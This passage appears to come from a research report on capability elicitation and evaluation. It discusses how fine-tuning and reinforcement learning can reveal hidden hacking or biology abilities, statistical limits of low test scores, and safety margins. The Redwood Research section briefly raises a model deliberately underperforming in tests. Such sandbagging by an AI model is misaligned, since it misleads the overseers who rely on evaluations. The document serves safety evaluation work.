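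An unreliable judge does the most damage when successes are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,024 attempts, about 10 right answers and 51 wrong ones will earn a reward. The training signal is still of some use, because a right answer is far more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one. But most of the rewards go to wrong answers, and the model may learn to write more of the kind the judge accepts. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the same danger with human graders who can't recognise a model's best work.

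Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need a grader, but it does need good solutions to imitate, and human solutions may not suit the model. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, in which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to work like those people might stop using a method that works better for it.

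### Models with extensive reinforcement learning

One-example training produced smaller gains in a model already trained to follow instructions, and practice at hacking improved gpt-oss only a little. A developer could therefore argue that its own reinforcement learning has already brought out most of the capabilities that further training would bring out.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is a counterexample. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was already a finished model that anyone could download. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with substantially more computation spent on post-training (the training that follows pretraining), including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved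 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%.

Three months earlier, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had assessed K3's hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The assessment included ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a known flaw into a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The institutes' scores and Moonshot's come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the assessment may have been accurate for K3 as released but a poor guide to what it could do after further training.

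This is weaker support for the argument than it first appears, because Moonshot used a lot of fine-tuning, and few attackers could repeat a training programme of that size. It is also unclear how much of the gain was elicitation, since so much varied practice could have taught the model new skills as well. The gpt-oss researchers, by contrast, had trained on only 264 hacking challenges. Together, the two cases suggest that heavy earlier training reduces what a small run can add, but they don't show that a large run would add little.

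### Zero successes in 50 attempts

Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all 50 of its attempts. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 6%. Wang and colleagues' training used 1,024 attempts per step, which would find many successes that the test could miss:

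| True success rate | Chance of no success in 50 attempts | Average successes in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 61 |
| 1% | 61% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 |

At a success rate of 1%, the test would probably show no ability, but one training step would produce about ten successes to reinforce. With groups of eight, most of these would be the only success in their group, so they would get GRPO's largest advantage. At 0.1%, a hundred steps would produce about a hundred successes even if the model did not improve.

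Spreading the 50 attempts over 50 different tasks doesn't fix the problem. If a model solves one of the tasks half the time and never solves the others, it will still score zero in half of such tests. But someone who trained it on that one task would have successes to reinforce in almost every group of attempts.

The example doesn't show that training would work, because the successes might be lucky guesses and a model's pass@k before training only imperfectly predicts its pass@1 afterwards. Training on long tasks can also be expensive, since a hacking exercise may take hours while a mathematics answer takes seconds. If each attempt cost $10, a training step of about 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000, and a hundred steps about $1 million. Fifty failures are therefore least reassuring for short tasks that a program can grade. For long tasks, an attacker might still train on shorter versions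 first, where attempts are cheaper and successes more common.

### Who could fine-tune the model

Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune a model whose parameters they can download. Small models are cheap to fine-tune. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters in about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 an hour for each processor. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Storing them at 16 bits each would take about 6 terabytes, the memory of more than 40 such processors, and training would need more. Compression would reduce this, but training the largest open models is probably beyond most people working alone. However, only one group needs to do it, because it can then publish the fine-tuned model for others to download.

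A company that keeps its parameters private may still sell fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024 and opened it to customers for its o4-mini model in 2025. The customer supplies the problems and a grader, and OpenAI runs the training on its own computers. An attacker who uses such a service needs no training hardware and much less expertise. But the company can inspect the problems and the grader, refuse suspicious requests, and restrict or close the service.

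The third route is to steal the model's parameters. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite expert opinion that determined states could do this to leading models. They also point out that evaluators who can fine-tune a private model have an advantage over attackers only while nobody steals it.

If outsiders can't fine-tune a model, a score without fine-tuning is closer to what its users can achieve, but it may still be too low. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime and no change to its parameters, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. In mathematics, putting the sail problem in the prompt gave one model most of the gain from training on it. Fine-tuning can therefore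 be a useful test even for a closed model, since it may reveal abilities that a better prompt or tool will later bring out.

### Hidden and missing knowledge

A few examples can bring out knowledge that a model already has, but someone has to supply any knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues produced models that lack knowledge about biological threats by filtering related material out of the pretraining data.

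The researchers trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier to restore some harmless scientific documents during the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. For comparison, they applied circuit-breaking to a model that had been pretrained on unfiltered data.

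The researchers tested for missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a four-option test on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this much better than the circuit-broken one. The difference was even clearer with unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the circuit-breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged. Unrelated text can't supply missing facts, so a model that recovers them this way must have had them already.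 Reinforcement learning would be a slow way to teach a model missing facts, because confirming a lucky guess about one fact doesn't help it answer questions about others.

An attacker may still be able to supply knowledge that a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run more. They expect good data to be the harder part for an attacker, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Their filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. None of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with such passages. A low score without search tools is therefore weak evidence of what the same model can do with them. But someone who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add less when a passage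 supplies the answer.

Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for removing precise facts than general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a scientific procedure, but can become rude or compliant without them. Their own evidence is limited to fairly small models and multiple-choice questions.

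Moonshot's attempt to limit K3.1 Pro had a much weaker effect. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. If both versions started from K3, which scored 33.3%, the released model improved 83% as much as the other version.

One likely reason is that the cuts came too late. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Exploiting software flaws also depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells for programming. Judging by the version without the cuts, further training could plausibly raise the released model's score by at least another nine points. An attacker might skip that training and use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored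 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

### Disagreement over upper limits

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. A success proves that an ability is present, but no principled method can show that evaluators have found every ability. They add that a model which narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts from material in its prompt. For misuse, they accept that evaluators could in principle provide a weaker assurance by finding more of what the model can do than attackers would, but they think current evaluations very probably fall short of this.

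Goemans and colleagues describe how a developer could make that weaker argument using a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Safety cases are an established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Theirs is an inability argument, meaning that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. In their example, the developer has to show that the model cannot help a "technical non-expert", who has more technical skill than a complete novice, do as well as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The evaluators choose capture-the-flag challenges that resemble this work, measure how well people at each level do, and compare those results with the model's.

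The argument also requires evidence that the evaluators did enough to elicit the model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues accept that limited elicitation may be enough if the likely attackers have little skill. For more capable attackers, they call for better prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, until further work adds little. A score without fine-tuning would therefore leave the most demanding version of their argument incomplete. Even fine-tuning might not be enough, because a state could have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold low enough that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous.

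Redwood Research separates two questions that evaluators often treat together. The first is whether other people could get more out of the model than the evaluators did, which depends on each group's skill and labour. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for instance, probably has more of both than the lone terrorists it stands in for. The second is whether the model might do better in use than in the test, perhaps because it deliberately underperformed. Comparing teams can't answer that. Fine-tuning may help, but a model might underperform on only one crucial task that the training set happens to leave out. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

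For misuse, much of the disagreement disappears once evaluators specify the attackers, their budget and the period the claim covers. Barnett and Thiergart deny that a test can establish a limit on what a model could ever do, but the other two positions require only a limit on what certain people could make it do during a certain period. A score without fine-tuning can support such a limit for people who cannot fine-tune the model and have no better prompts or tools than the evaluators. If the model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to any change. A developer that releases the parameters can still repeat the test but can no longer respond in this way. No evaluation team can reproduce the work of everyone who might try to improve an open model in the years after its release.

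### The cost of stronger tests

Evaluators can make a low score more informative in several ways, including repeated sampling and reinforcement learning. If a model never succeeds, excluding a success rate above p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p attempts. Reinforcement learning takes many more. The sail run had made most of its progress by step 60, after about 61,000 attempts.

| Method | Cost at $1 per attempt | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
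|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | $300 to exclude a rate above 1%, $3,000 for 0.1% | Rare successes | Doesn't show how reliable training could make them |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a few solutions | The solutions, a short training run and a repeat of the test | Ability hidden by format, refusal or deliberate underperformance | Needs solutions about as good as the model's best |
| Reinforcement learning on a few problems | About $61,000 for 60 steps | Ability that shows up as occasional success | Needs a reliable grader and some early successes |
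| Extrapolation from learning curves | Several training runs of increasing length | What a larger budget might achieve | Can miss a sudden rise |
| Safety margin | No computation, but safeguards for some models that don't need them | Nothing, though it allows for untested gains | Nobody knows how large it should be |

Supervised fine-tuning on a few solutions is the best candidate for a routine test, since a single solution was enough to bring out hidden abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's audit. Sampling more attempts is worthwhile when a program can grade the answers, partly because it shows whether the model produces any correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce. A few genuine successes would make that more expensive training run easier to justify.

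Extrapolation works best when a model has already begun to improve. The sail run was clearly slowing by step 60, so a forecast from its early scores might have come close to its later ones. A model that starts at zero gives a forecaster much less information. For example, Qu's three models that had learned two operations separately all started at zero on combinations, and only one improved.

The size of a safety margin should depend on who might train the model. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60%, and trial runs on similar models have raised scores by as much as 15 points. The developer would then introduce safeguards at 45%. That margin would have covered the few points that fine-tuning added to gpt-oss's hacking score, but not the rise of almost 48 points between K3 and K3.1 Pro. To allow for a rise that large, the developer would have to introduce safeguards at about 12%, a score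 many harmless models might exceed. A margin based on small training runs is therefore reasonable protection against individuals and small groups, but not against a laboratory with resources like Moonshot's.
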